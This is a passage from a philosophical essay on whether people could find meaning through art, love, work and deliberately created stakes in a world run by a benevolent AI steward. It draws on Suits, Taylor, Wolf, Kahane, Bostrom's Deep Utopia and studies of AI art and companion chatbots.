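Suits left art out of his Utopia because he thought it would have no subject matter there. Art, he wrote, is about what people do and feel, including their hopes, fears, moral dilemmas and flaws of character, and none of these would exist once people had solved every problem. He anticipated the objection that abstract painting is an exception, and replied that form and content are harder to separate than this implies.

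Wildman and Archer (2019), in *Playing with Art in Suits' Utopia*, grant Suits all of this for the sake of argument, but try to show that Utopians would still make art as part of their games. They begin with video games such as *Braid*, in which the player reverses time in a story about regret, and which many people consider both a game and a work of art. The philosopher Brock Rough denies that anything can be both. He argues that a game in Suits's sense needs a goal that makes sense without its rules, but someone engaging with an artwork aims to appreciate the whole work, including its rules if the work is a game.

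Wildman and Archer get around Rough's argument by inventing games that contain art without being art. In one, adapted from the card game *Dixit*, a player names an artistic theme in one of the surreal pictures in their hand, the others add pictures that might also fit, and everyone guesses which card came from the first player. Players must interpret the pictures to play it properly. In another, Visual Art Challenge, players turn over five colours and three themes, such as "tragic" or "sublime", make pictures that use them all, and vote on the results. Utopians who would play backgammon have no obvious reason to refuse this game. Wildman and Archer compare such painting to archery, which people still practise as a sport although there are now better weapons.

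They show that Suits was wrong to say there would be no art, but the art they describe is rather odd. Someone who paints a tragic picture because of a tile marked "tragic" may have nothing in particular to express.

The steward's residents don't need this defence, because the steward has dealt with war and poverty but not with jealousy, bereavement or bad marriages, which are the subjects of many songs. Residents would know some subjects only at second hand, as most readers of *War and Peace* know Napoleon's invasion of Russia. They could also write songs, possibly very good ones, about new subjects such as a council that used to look after a river.

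### What a human author adds

It is harder to say why people should keep making art if machines make it better. The steward could fill the chapel with a flawless performance on any night that Nerys's choir sings. The choir could still offer achievement. The philosopher Denis Dutton argued in 1979 that a work of art is partly a performance, which is why listeners who admire a dazzling piano recording feel cheated when they learn that an engineer sped it up. The choir could also offer communication, just as a love song means more when the singer is in love.

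Audiences care who made a work, but only modestly. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports that people rate creative writing lower if they believe an AI wrote it or helped to write it. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2% across 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, according to *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of the research. The effect was small, at 0.24 standard deviations. It seems to arise because people find such writing less authentic, and none of the remedies the researchers tried got rid of it.

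In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) gave 556 people passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and imitations by GPT-4, with correct labels, false labels or none. The labels biased people towards supposedly human work by 13.7 percentage points, and biased thirteen AI models that did the same task by 34.3 points. Haverals thinks the models picked up this bias from people during training. If the steward shared it, it might value the choir's music more because people made it.

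De Rooij's *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* combines the results of earlier experiments. Telling people that an AI had made a picture had small negative effects on how they perceived it and felt about it, and a moderate negative effect on the meaning they found in it. This is roughly what one would expect if people value art as communication. But the bias varied with age, and De Rooij doubts that it is fixed. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that Berg's team doesn't know whether the penalty for AI writing will last.

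Without a label, people often can't tell whether a human or an AI made a work. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people made this judgement about 50 pictures. The median participant got 60% right, and the two pictures most often chosen as favourites were both AI-made. Participants judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people said this of the same pictures only 54.6% of the time. Even among the participants most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite. The study can't show whether people enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, or think a human made it because they enjoy it. Either way, someone who feels that an artist is speaking to them through an AI-made picture is making a milder version of the mistake that Nozick's deceived husband makes about his family.

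Makers may also lose some sense of meaning. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which everyone read the same three advertising slogans, but half were told that software had written them. Those people found the task less meaningful.

Human art had a 6% advantage in these experiments, where participants judged work by people they had never met. Professional novelists would have reason to worry if human art had to survive on that advantage alone. But a small-town choir sings mostly to neighbours and relatives, and parents put a child's drawing on the fridge without comparing it with others. Kolodny's account of love applies fairly well to such art, because its value comes partly from a history the maker and audience share. The steward's machines therefore threaten Nerys's choir less than they threaten someone who wants to write the best novel of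 the century.

### If people stop wanting one another

All of this assumes that people will keep wanting one another's company. Nerys's love makes Ifan irreplaceable to her, but it doesn't ensure that he will need her. He might come to prefer an artificial companion that is never tired or cross. Kolodny's theory doesn't obviously rule this out, because a companion that had talked to Ifan every night since he was three would have a history with him too. A defender could reply that a relationship requires two parties who care about each other, so a machine that feels nothing can't have one, but Ifan might not find that persuasive.

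Yudkowsky (2009), in *Interpersonal Entanglement*, argues against perfect artificial lovers, which he assumes would have no feelings. He was responding to an online remark that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls" would be an improvement for most of humanity. He thinks romance may be the most complicated thing people do, because two brains each respond to what the other feels. If people got the same pleasure from a machine designed to please them, the most complex human enjoyment would become something they do alone. He argues that many people would be tempted, because evolution did not shape men and women to make each other happy. He imagines men and women moving to opposite sides of the galaxy with their machines.

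Yudkowsky would prefer to change the desires or behaviour of both sexes slightly, so that most of the needless frustration disappeared but people still loved partners whom nobody had designed for them. In the steward's world, the steward would presumably make these changes, and some residents might find that more alarming than designed partners. He also admits that he can't show why his wish for humanity to stay together should bind people who don't share it.

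One of his readers pointed out that an artificial partner need not be simple. A chess player may find a computer a more interesting opponent than any human, and a designer could make a companion just as demanding. If that is right, complexity is not a good reason to prefer a human partner. A better objection is that effort made for a partner who feels nothing benefits nobody, except perhaps the person making it.

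An experiment gives this complaint some support. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, talk to a supportive chatbot named Sam, or write a sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Li suggests that chatbot users "never have the chance to give something back". This explanation fits the idea that people need to be needed, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

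People may still come to want such companions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some got a version adjusted to seek a relationship, and others got a colder one. At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Even so, the warmer versions left people more attached to the AI and increased their wish for future AI companionship by 5.83 points, with no detectable benefit to their emotional or social health. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. If many people in the steward's world chose such companions over one another, that would therefore be weak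 evidence that the companions were better for them.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. It found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or social health. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed 439 users of Character.AI, a similar service, for about a year. Heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The associations were small, and some users may have turned to chatbots because they already had little company.

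We can learn little from these trials about how a companion made by the steward would affect people. Kirk and colleagues used a model far less capable than the best systems of its time, and no participant had grown up with it. The steward could let each household decide whether to have a companion. Nerys could then keep them out of her own house, but she couldn't make the other children in the valley come round to play if they preferred to stay home with theirs.

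## Making a difference when machines could do it better

Mair Bevan sings next to Nerys in the altos and has worked nights at the cottage hospital for twenty-two years. The steward lets her carry on, although its machines would now look after her patients better than she does. A climber could still value the difficulty of the climb, but Mair became a nurse because ill people needed looking after, and she has begun to wonder whether she still contributes anything. According to several well-known theories, a life that contributes to nothing of value has little or no meaning.

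### Sisyphus and the temple

Philosophers often approach the question through a man who contributes nothing. The Greek gods condemned Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill for ever, only for it to roll back down each time. Taylor (1967), in *The Meaning of Life*, calls this a perfect image of meaninglessness and varies the story to find out what is missing. Shrinking the stone to a pebble doesn't help, so the toil isn't the problem. Giving Sisyphus a new stone each time doesn't help either. But if the stones stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful, lasting temple, his labour would have a point, even if someone might still say it wasn't worth the effort. In another version, the gods put a substance in his veins that makes him long to roll stones. He is now delighted with his sentence, but the stones still roll back down, and Taylor at first says that his existence has gained no meaning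 at all.

Up to this point Taylor seems to think that an activity has meaning if it leads to something significant and fairly lasting. He then changes his mind. Few human works last, which he illustrates with a ruined farmhouse where a family once sang and made plans and bugs now live in the sofa. A finished temple would also leave Sisyphus with nothing to do but look at it for eternity, which Taylor considers infinitely boring. He decides that the builders of ancient civilizations got their meaning from the work of building, whatever happened to the results, and that the Sisyphus who longs to roll stones may have the better kind of meaning after all.

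This would suit the steward, because residents could have meaningful lives just by wanting to do whatever they were doing. It would also suit a more sinister steward that made people want whatever it had left them. Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, her Tanner Lectures at Princeton, argues that wanting isn't enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007) quotes her slogan: "Meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness." A person has to care about something that is worth caring about, which rules out a life spent on long-distance spitting or collecting a big ball of string. Hauskeller (2016), in *Susan Wolf on Meaning in Life*, explains that in her view fulfilment gives a life meaning only when it is fitting. The Sisyphus with the substance in his veins is fulfilled by something that doesn't merit fulfilment.

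Thaddeus Metz puts less weight than Wolf on how a person feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an imaginary Mother Teresa whose charity work bores her. Wolf would deny that the work gives her life meaning. Metz thinks it gives her some, and would give her more if she took pride in it. For Metz, meaning requires that people use their rational nature well and direct it towards what is good, and according to Hammerton, this has to produce value in the world.

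None of these stories quite matches Mair's. Suppose that Sisyphus's stones do go into the temple, but that the gods have a crane standing by. If he had sat down, they would have used the crane, and the temple would have gone up sooner and with straighter walls. Still, his stones are in it, and people pray under them. Whether he contributed to the temple depends on how we measure contribution.

### Producing a good and making a difference

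One measure is how much good a person's act produces. Another is counterfactual dependence, the degree to which the outcome would have differed if the person had acted differently:

difference made = value of the world with the act − value of the world if she had left it undone and others had responded

How others would respond matters a great deal. If Mair stays at home, the hospital finds somebody else to look after her patients that night. Suppose, using invented figures, that a night of her nursing gives the patients 10 units of benefit, while a human stand-in would give them 9.5 and a machine would give them 12.

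| Who would cover the shift | What Mair produces | What the patients would get without her | Difference Mair makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A human stand-in | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| A machine | 10 | 12 | −2 |

Mair does the same work in each case. *My last three years of work*, an essay on the end of employment, argues that what usually matters to an employer is whether a model is better than the person who would otherwise do the task, not whether it is better than the best human in the world. The difference Mair makes likewise depends on who would take her shift if she didn't.

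The theories differ over which column matters. Consequentialist theories, on which a life gets its meaning from its good effects, fit most naturally with the last column, because consequentialists judge an act by comparing outcomes. On that reading, Mair's shifts added a little meaning to her life before the machines came and add none now. A consequentialist could count production instead, but would have to explain why Mair gets credit for 10 units when the patients end up 2 units worse off. Metz's requirement, as Hammerton states it, sounds more like production. By the end of his essay, Taylor needs neither figure and would ask only whether Mair wants to be there.

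Neither figure appears in Wolf's theory, but both are relevant to it. Nursing is plainly worth caring about, and Mair cares about it. It is less clear that nursing someone who would do better without her is equally worthwhile. If she goes home in the morning feeling that she has done her patients good, part of that feeling may no longer be fitting.

Ordinary judgements about rescues suggest that both measures count. Suppose a woman pulls a child out of a river while another swimmer is one stroke behind her. She has made almost no difference, yet hardly anyone would say that she did nothing worth doing. People would judge her quite differently if the other swimmer was much faster and the child stayed under for an extra minute because she insisted on going first. It seems that an act can be meaningful when it makes almost no difference, but not when it makes the outcome much worse than it would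 otherwise have been. So a machine that merely equalled Mair would be much less of a threat to her than a better one.

Mair might also stop making a negative difference by changing what she does. If the machine gave the drugs and watched the monitors while she sat with whoever couldn't sleep, the patients might get 12.5 units, and she would again make a difference of 0.5. This works only if she has something to add and the patients prefer her company to the machine's.

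### Importance is not the same as meaning

Part of what Mair has lost may be importance. In *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, the philosopher Kahane holds that a thing's importance within a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the intrinsic value there (what is good or bad in itself), compared with everything else in the domain. He notes that this difference could be either the value the thing actually brings about or the value that would have been lost or gained without it, which correspond to Mair's two figures.

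Kahane rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that importance requires a large causal impact and that humanity must therefore be insignificant in so large a universe. He imagines a device that lets people shift the orbits of lifeless planets in distant galaxies. They would have enormous causal power, but using it wouldn't make anything better or worse, and few would use it in the hope of mattering. He also thinks that importance doesn't require causal impact. If Max Brod had burned Kafka's manuscripts as Kafka asked, nobody would have read them, but Kahane thinks Kafka would still have been an important writer. This argument helps humanity as a whole more than it helps Mair. If there is no other life in the universe, everything of value in it is on Earth, and people don't need to affect distant galaxies to matter.

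His theory also explains how Mair can lose importance without doing anything worse than before. Ben Jonson was an important Elizabethan playwright, but he would have been far more important if Shakespeare had died very young. Every resident is now in Jonson's position, outdone in medicine, engineering and flood control. *On Keeping Things in Proportion* (2019) explores a stronger view, Proportionalism, which holds that how much it is fitting to care about something depends on its share of all the value in the world. If the steward made the world a thousand times more valuable, Mair's 10 units would merit a thousandth as much concern as before. A patient in pain could reasonably object that the happiness of strangers doesn't make it less fitting to care about her.

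Even so, people can lose importance without losing meaning. In *Importance, Fame, And Death*, Kahane describes someone who lives with quiet decency, faces adversity bravely and brings up a flourishing family. Such a life is admirable and meaningful, although the world would not be very different overall without it. Kahane also suggests that Bill Clinton's life may be more meaningful since he left the White House, though Clinton is now much less important. He adds that anyone would understand if Clinton still felt a loss.

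Kahane thinks this kind of loss is real, because importance can be worth having for one's own sake. His example is a scientist with a chance of curing cancer. She should want above all that somebody finds the cure, but she may also want, less strongly, to find it herself. It would be vicious to want the cure found only if she is the one who finds it. By this standard, Mair is entitled to be sorry that the machine is better than she is, but not to hope that it breaks down.

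### Shallow and deep redundancy

Nick Bostrom distinguishes two stages of the problem in *Deep Utopia*. In the first, which he calls shallow redundancy, machines do people's jobs. He considers this stage relatively superficial and proposes a culture of leisure in response, in which education prepares people for hobbies, conversation, sport, nature, spirituality and the arts. Hammerton finds this part of the book especially persuasive, partly because Bostrom gives historical examples of such cultures.

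In the second stage, called deep redundancy, even leisure and self-improvement no longer need effort. Tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they slept, and an AI could edit a language or a branch of mathematics straight into the brain. Nerys runs to be fit enough to climb. Shallow redundancy would give her more time to run, but deep redundancy would leave her no reason to run unless she likes it. A steward that takes over only the large decisions and the economy has brought about shallow redundancy. If it also provided these treatments, it would bring about much of deep redundancy.

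Bostrom concedes that on Metz's theory, lives in a deep utopia would lack one ingredient of meaning, because people whose effort is entirely redundant can't orient themselves towards the good in a way that produces value. He may be conceding more than he has to. People whose effort is redundant make no difference to the outcome, but they can still produce something of value, and the relief Mair's patients feel at three in the morning still comes from her. Someone who accepted the concession could answer that producing 10 units of value when 12 were available isn't producing value in any sense that matters. That seems fair when the patients are worse off as a result, but less convincing when a person and a machine would do equally well.

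Bostrom first replies that other goods might make up for the loss. People with enhanced minds could experience more pleasure and beauty than anyone alive today, and AI could keep them active by setting them absorbing tasks as an artificial purpose. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a walk in the woods at sunrise that combines the joy of a first child's birth with Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity. He adds that people who felt like this all the time might be wrong about their own lives, like Nozick's deceived husband.

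Hammerton complains that Bostrom never does the weighing this reply requires. Whether wonderful experiences can compensate for a shortage of meaning depends on how the different goods in a life count against one another, which is hard to establish. Enough pleasure can always make up for lost meaning if the two simply add up, but no amount can if a life needs a certain amount of meaning before pleasure can make it good. Bostrom's optimism depends on something closer to the first view, and he doesn't argue for it. The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, doubts that one set of weights would suit everybody. He notes that Bostrom says little about honour or having a great many descendants, which many people in the past would have ranked among the most important goods.

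The second reply is that loving and appreciating the good is already a way of being oriented towards it. A deep utopia would contain more to appreciate, and people would be better at appreciating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, however, that theories that count some activities as objectively worthwhile typically tie meaning to the exercise of agency, though a few recent writers think that being loved, or even resting, can give a life some meaning. Bostrom's suggestion is more moderate than theirs, because paying close attention to a fugue is at least something a person does. Astral Codex Ten points out that many scholars spend their lives appreciating great books and that nobody calls those lives meaningless, but scholars also teach and publish. A widower who listens to Bach every night and never mentions it to anyone is a purer example of appreciation. His evenings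 surely have some meaning, so Bostrom is right that production isn't always necessary.

Appreciation might not be enough for Mair. She can rightly admire the machine on her ward, but when she admired good nursing at nineteen, it made her want to do some herself. Loving something usually includes wanting to contribute to it, and in a deep utopia nobody could act usefully on that wish.

### Bostrom's own theory of meaning

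Bostrom then offers a theory he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". According to a Goodreads reviewer who copied out the definition, a purpose is the meaning of someone's life if it is encompassing for that person, if the person has strong reason to embrace it, and if that reason comes from a context of justification outside the person's "mundane existence". Chace, who writes about the future of work, takes "encompassing" to mean that the purpose absorbs a lot of the person's time and energy.

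The man who has sued his neighbour over a hedge for thirty years meets the first condition and fails the other two. A nun who has given her life to prayer meets all three, if her faith gives her the reasons she thinks it does. She may never cure or feed anybody, and no machine can pray in her place. The definition doesn't mention effects on the world, so it allows for meaning in a deep utopia, as Hammerton says, and also under the steward, which lets people worship as they like.

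The theory is less helpful to residents who aren't religious. Bringing up Ifan is encompassing, and Nerys has every reason to do it, but her reasons seem to come from inside her ordinary life, because he is her son. If so, under the theory, motherhood isn't the meaning of her life. A parent might reply that a child's good is a reason from outside her own existence. Perhaps it is, but then the word "mundane" excludes little. Someone who finds it obvious that a devoted mother has a meaningful life will probably trust that judgement more than the definition.

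Hammerton regrets that Bostrom doesn't defend his theory against its competitors. The book leaves unclear how fully Bostrom endorses the theory. A dean cuts short the fictional Bostrom's last lecture, and Chace quotes the students' complaint that the answer "got lost in the literary upholstery".

### What Amodei and Altman expect

The people building these machines have mostly been optimistic that humans will still find purpose. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he writes that if progress continues, AI will within a few years be "better than humans at essentially everything". But he doesn't think purpose depends on being the best at something. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he pointed out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem very troubled by it, and that he is happy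 trying to get faster at cycling up a mountain. He thought meaning comes mostly from human relationships. In the 2026 essay, he adds that people can find purpose in stories and projects they love, but that society will have to stop tying self-worth to economic value and might manage the change badly.

The cyclist doesn't need to make a difference. He can be slower than everyone else and still have ridden up the mountain. But a nurse's patient is worse off if the nurse is worse at the job. Gervet wrote his reply to *Machines of Loving Grace* with people like her in mind. He praises Amodei for admitting that AI would drive most of science and the economy, while other optimists quietly assume that humans will stay in charge. But the people Gervet describes as finding meaning in making things happen include doctors, who want to save lives.

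Mair may not be able to count on her patients always wanting a human being beside them. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, reports that Amodei doubts this preference will protect jobs. He says many people already prefer to have emotionally difficult conversations with an AI, and that during his sister's pregnancy Anthropic's model Claude gave her better support and diagnostic help than her medical providers did. This is consistent with his view that meaning comes from relationships, since being someone's sibling is different from providing them a service. But it suggests that Mair will have to find those relationships with friends and family rather than patients.

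Sam Altman is more confident that people will go on caring about one another and won't care much about machines. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he imagined a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago looking at present-day jobs and thinking them fake. He hopes the jobs of the far future would look just as fake to people today, and has no doubt that they will feel important to the people doing them. But the farmer would be wrong about many present jobs. A radiographer might seem to him to be only pressing buttons in a dark room, but that work helps patients live longer. If a future job did achieve nothing, its holder's satisfaction would be like that of Taylor's Sisyphus, who wants to roll stones only because of a substance in his veins.

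### Workers who are already replaceable

Amodei's remark about not being the best in the world is one version of a more general reply, that almost every worker is already replaceable. If a bus driver resigns, someone else is driving the bus within a month, and the passengers hardly notice. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about whole lives, saying that most people make no unique contribution and are "just sort of getting by". The argument is that these people don't conclude that their lives are meaningless, so the steward's residents needn't either.

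*Socially Useless Jobs* (2019), by the economists Robert Dur and Max van Lent, examined survey answers from more than 100,000 workers in 47 countries. About 8% thought their job was socially useless, and another 17% were doubtful. Far more than a quarter of workers must be replaceable, so most people seem to judge their work by what it produces, without subtracting what a substitute would have produced. But the survey asked about usefulness, not meaning, and people may like their jobs for other reasons. *Anthropic: My last three years of work* lists meaning, social connection and status among the personal benefits of work.

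Replaceable workers today often make a bigger difference than they seem to, which weakens the comparison with the steward's world. Suppose the hospital has two wards and only one spare nurse, Gareth, who gives 9.5 units on either ward. If Mair works too, they cover both wards and the total is 19.5. If she stays at home, Gareth can cover only one ward and the total is 9.5. Mair therefore adds 10 units, although Gareth could have done her job nearly as well. Good nurses are scarce, so anyone who replaces her has to leave other work. The steward, however, can build a machine for every ward. Each machine gives 12 units, so the total is 24 without Mair and falls to 22 if she takes one of the wards.

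Replaceable workers also matter as a group. One nurse can resign without much harm, but if every nurse resigned, people would die. Kahane similarly notes that removing one person from the world may change little, but removing everyone would change a great deal. A nurse today can take some pride in belonging to a workforce that patients couldn't do without. In the steward's hospitals, by contrast, patients would be slightly better off if all the human nurses left.

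The experience of replaceable workers is good evidence that people can find meaning in work without being the best at it or making much difference individually, but it is poor evidence about work that nobody needs a human to do. Retired people may be a closer comparison. Many no longer do anything the economy needs and still live meaningful lives, but they can look back on forty years when somebody did need them, which Ifan's generation could not do.

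Some tasks remain because nobody else could do them. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. Only they can do that, even if a machine stores every photograph of her. Nursing is different, because patients mostly need to get better, whoever treats them. The steward could make Mair necessary again by keeping its machines off her ward on Thursday nights, but patients there on those nights would be 2 units worse off.

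## Creating stakes on purpose

Keeping the machines off Mair's ward on Thursdays would give her important work, but her patients would be worse off. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom looks for reasons to act that don't depend on anyone staying ill. He thinks people need such reasons for more than relief from boredom. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), he compares the things people have to do, such as earning the rent and brushing their teeth, to the outer shell that holds an insect's soft parts together. The steward removes many of these necessities, and Bostrom proposes ways to replace them. Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten presents his proposals as answers to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating.

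### Goals that somebody sets

An artificial purpose, a goal set up to give someone a reason to act, is the easiest thing to supply. Bostrom's example is golf. Pursuing such a goal still requires Suits's lusory attitude, but an AI can now design the goal.

Suppose the steward, which knows Nerys's legs and tastes well, sets her a round of twenty-three summits to finish on foot between one full moon and the next. It might suit her better than anything she would have thought of herself, and taking it on would give her a reason to get up at four in the morning. But the reason lasts only as long as she wants it to. If her knee hurts on the ninth summit and she gives up, nobody is worse off, and the steward can have another round ready by the evening. Bostrom admits that such purposes are in some sense "fake" compared with the many things that actually need doing today. Hammerton expects AI-designed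 challenges to fully satisfy some people, while others would still ask what the point was.

### Staking someone's happiness

A goal is harder to drop if somebody else suffers when you drop it. In Alexander's version of this device, Mair would pledge to be sad unless Nerys climbs Everest. If Mair couldn't stay sad on her own, technology could keep her sad. Nerys cares about Mair, so she has a reason to climb. No machine can do it for her, because being carried to the summit wouldn't meet Mair's condition. Mair agrees because giving a friend a purpose is also a way of making a difference.

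If Mair would really be sad, Nerys has a real reason to prevent that, but climbing Everest is a very roundabout way to do it. The obvious way is to ask Mair to take the pledge back. If the technology prevents Mair from doing so, Nerys does have to climb, but the arrangement then looks more like blackmail than friendship. Some parents similarly tell a daughter that it will break their hearts if she doesn't become a doctor. This gives her a real reason to study medicine, but she may resent it for the rest of her life.

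The pledge also costs more the better it works:

expected cost = chance of failure × suffering if the attempt fails

For the climb to be a challenge with high stakes, Nerys must have a substantial chance of failing, and Mair must suffer a lot if she does. If Mair would lose 20 units of happiness and Nerys has a 30% chance of failing, the expected loss is 6 units, so the purpose has to be worth more than that to the two of them. The same calculation applies to any way of creating stakes that relies on letting something bad happen to people who fail.

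Alexander calls this sort of solution a little "gimmicky", and Bostrom calls his own two-person example "a bit hokey", but Bostrom thinks subtler versions are common. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed him on Clearer Thinking, suggests that a couple might be disappointed by a very good wedding speech if their friend had simply got it from an AI. The Independent mentions another of Bostrom's examples, a gift that someone makes by hand to express a feeling for the recipient.

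These cases aren't gimmicks. A bride wants her friend to write the speech because they are friends, not to keep the friend busy, and that wish gives the friend a reason to write it. Mair, by contrast, made her pledge only because Nerys was short of a purpose, so Nerys would be solving a problem that Mair had created for her to solve.

### Contests that a town cares about

Alexander suggests that a more natural form of the pledge would be a sporting competition that a community cares about, such as the World Cup. Nerys's choir could enter an eisteddfod, a Welsh festival of competitive music and poetry. A few hundred people in the town would badly want it to win for reasons unrelated to Nerys's need for a purpose, such as having an aunt among the sopranos or disliking the choir from the next valley. They will be miserable if the altos sing flat. That gives the altos a good reason to learn their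 notes, and it would be odd to call that reason fake.

Contests also never run out, because only one choir can win however rich the world becomes. Bostrom makes this point about two billionaires who both want to own the world's biggest yacht. For the same reason, though, winning adds little overall. If Nerys's choir wins, the people in the next valley go home unhappy, so she greatly affects who is happy but barely changes the total amount of happiness. The two choirs do create something valuable together, a contest worth hearing, but the losers contribute to that too.

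Alexander is less sure than Bostrom that sport would survive. He imagines scientists who understand genes and training so well that a computer can predict exactly what every weightlifter will lift in two years. Only a few people with the right genes would compete, and one of them would lose because he missed a training session to attend his mother's funeral. Team games would be harder to predict, but forecasters might still put a baseball team's chances of winning at 78.6%. Engineered bodies would add further problems, since victory might go to whoever could buy the best one, and it would be hard even to define an unfair advantage.

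The steward could keep its forecasts to itself and inspect the athletes' bodies, but sport would then depend on the steward's discretion. The problem is smaller for choirs, because judges disagree about what good singing is. People also enjoy plenty of races in which everybody knows who the fastest runner is.

### Rituals and promises to the dead

Some traditions continue only if people themselves carry them on. Bostrom says that a community couldn't honour such a tradition by building robots to perform the rituals, and Alexander observes that no robot can go to church for someone at Easter or fast for them on Yom Kippur. Suppose Nerys's grandfather, a quarryman, asked her to sing a hymn every year at the graves of the men who died in a rockfall, and she promised to. If she stayed at home, she would break her promise even if the steward filled the graveyard with perfect singing. Unlike Mair,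 who could release her from the climb, her grandfather can't release her from this promise, and he didn't ask her in order to give her something to do. Tradition is the strongest of Bostrom's devices, because it gives Nerys a reason that comes from outside her own wishes and applies only to her.

It has its own weaknesses. Some people may doubt that singing does the dead any good, although anyone who agrees with Parfit about the man who worked to preserve Venice will think it can. The hymn also takes only an hour a year. A monk can fill a life with ritual, but most people's rituals leave nearly all of the week free. And nobody can create these reasons on demand. If the steward noticed that Nerys had nothing to do and made up a custom for her, pretending it was old, or if she asked a dying neighbour to make her promise something, the result would have the same problem as Mair's pledge.

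Alexander's doubts about religion go further. He thinks that if people became clever enough to find out which religion was true, worship might become pointless or a chore like paying taxes. People who could edit the sinfulness out of their minds would have nothing to confess. These worries apply more to a world of redesigned minds than to the steward's world, where residents can still wonder whether God exists.

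Bostrom answers the complaint that such reasons are too slight to live by. He compares them to the stars, which the sun hides during the day. Injustice and illness now take up so much attention that people overlook "quiet values" such as honouring ancestors or giving a friendship a beautiful shape. He thinks it would be right to give these values more weight once the urgent problems were gone. The comparison supports the idea that people would notice these values more, but not that the values would deserve more weight. Stars are easier to see at night but no brighter, and Nerys might likewise notice the hymn more without its mattering more. Still, people now neglect many such things simply because they are busy, so this neglect is a poor guide to how much those things matter.

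### A climb with a 1 percent risk of death

None of these devices puts anyone's life at risk. Utopia-free zones would, because they have no machines to save people and death there is permanent. Bostrom mentions them only in passing in *Deep Utopia*, but those sentences are the only ones in the book that Alexander liked without reservation.

People have proposed no-rescue zones for the American wilderness. *What ever happened to the proposals for no-rescue zones for backpackers?* quotes Leo McAvoy, a University of Minnesota professor who complained in 1987 that people wanted high adventure but made others pay when it went wrong. More recently, Coon argued in *Hike at Your Own Risk* for areas of public land where the government could not send rescuers. Coon hoped to deter inexperienced hikers who set off with only a phone, and to spare search teams the expense and danger. These arguments would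 not apply under the steward, whose machines cost the residents nothing and put no rescuer in danger. Anyone who wanted a no-rescue zone there would have to want it for the sake of the people who enter it.

People already risk death to climb Everest. *Mountaineers on Mount Everest* (Huey, Carroll and colleagues, 2020) covers people making their first attempt in spring by the usual routes. Between 2006 and 2019, 1.1% of the men and 0.5% of the women died. About two thirds of climbers reached the summit, roughly twice the share in 1990–2005. Better weather forecasts and ropes fixed along much of the route probably helped.

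Suppose Nerys plans a climb on which 1 climber in 100 would die if nobody came to help. If she can call the steward at any moment and it always arrives in time, almost nobody dies, because almost everyone in trouble would rather live. She still has a 1% chance of getting into serious trouble, but now she would call for help, and could lose the summit and be embarrassed in front of the choir. Those are the stakes of a game, so a climber who wanted her life to depend on her own skill has not got what she wanted.

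Now suppose that she and 999 other climbers renounce rescue before setting out that year. Without rescue, ten of them will die. Say that four die instantly and six lie injured for hours, begging the steward to come. If it refuses, a supposedly benevolent power lets six people die whom it could easily save. If it comes, only four die, so the risk was really 0.4%. The next year's climbers will then know that the steward rescues even people who have renounced rescue. The steward can offer the full 1% risk only if people believe that it will ignore their pleas.

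Alexander considers arranging a safe word beforehand. But a climber who remembers the safe word will use it, which makes rescue available on request again. Alexander then asks whether the law should allow zones without a safe word, and leaves this as a tough question.

Nerys should probably be allowed to change her mind, even though she made her decision calmly and knew she might feel differently in a crevasse. Ulysses's crew were right to obey his order to ignore him when he begged them to untie him. But the ropes saved Ulysses from the Sirens, whereas Nerys's earlier decision would kill her. He was also bewitched, while she has learned what it is like to be dying on a mountain, which she could only guess at the bottom. Hospitals let patients who have refused treatment change their minds for as long as they can say so, and a climber should probably have the same right. The argument for holding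 someone to an earlier decision doesn't apply to Ifan, who is nine and never made one.

A steward that accepted this could still allow real danger by keeping its machines far away. If help took six hours to arrive, the steward could answer every call and still sometimes come too late. This is much closer to present-day mountaineering, where people may want to help a climber but be unable to reach her. The steward could also make the zone hard to enter. *31 Laws of Fun*, a summary of Yudkowsky's essays on fun theory, recommends making more dangerous options harder to unlock. Requiring a year's wait and a record of earlier climbs would keep out most people who hadn't thought about it. With these measures, the steward would receive fewer pleas for help and refuse none, but somebody would still have chosen the six-hour delay.

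### A shortcut that is always there

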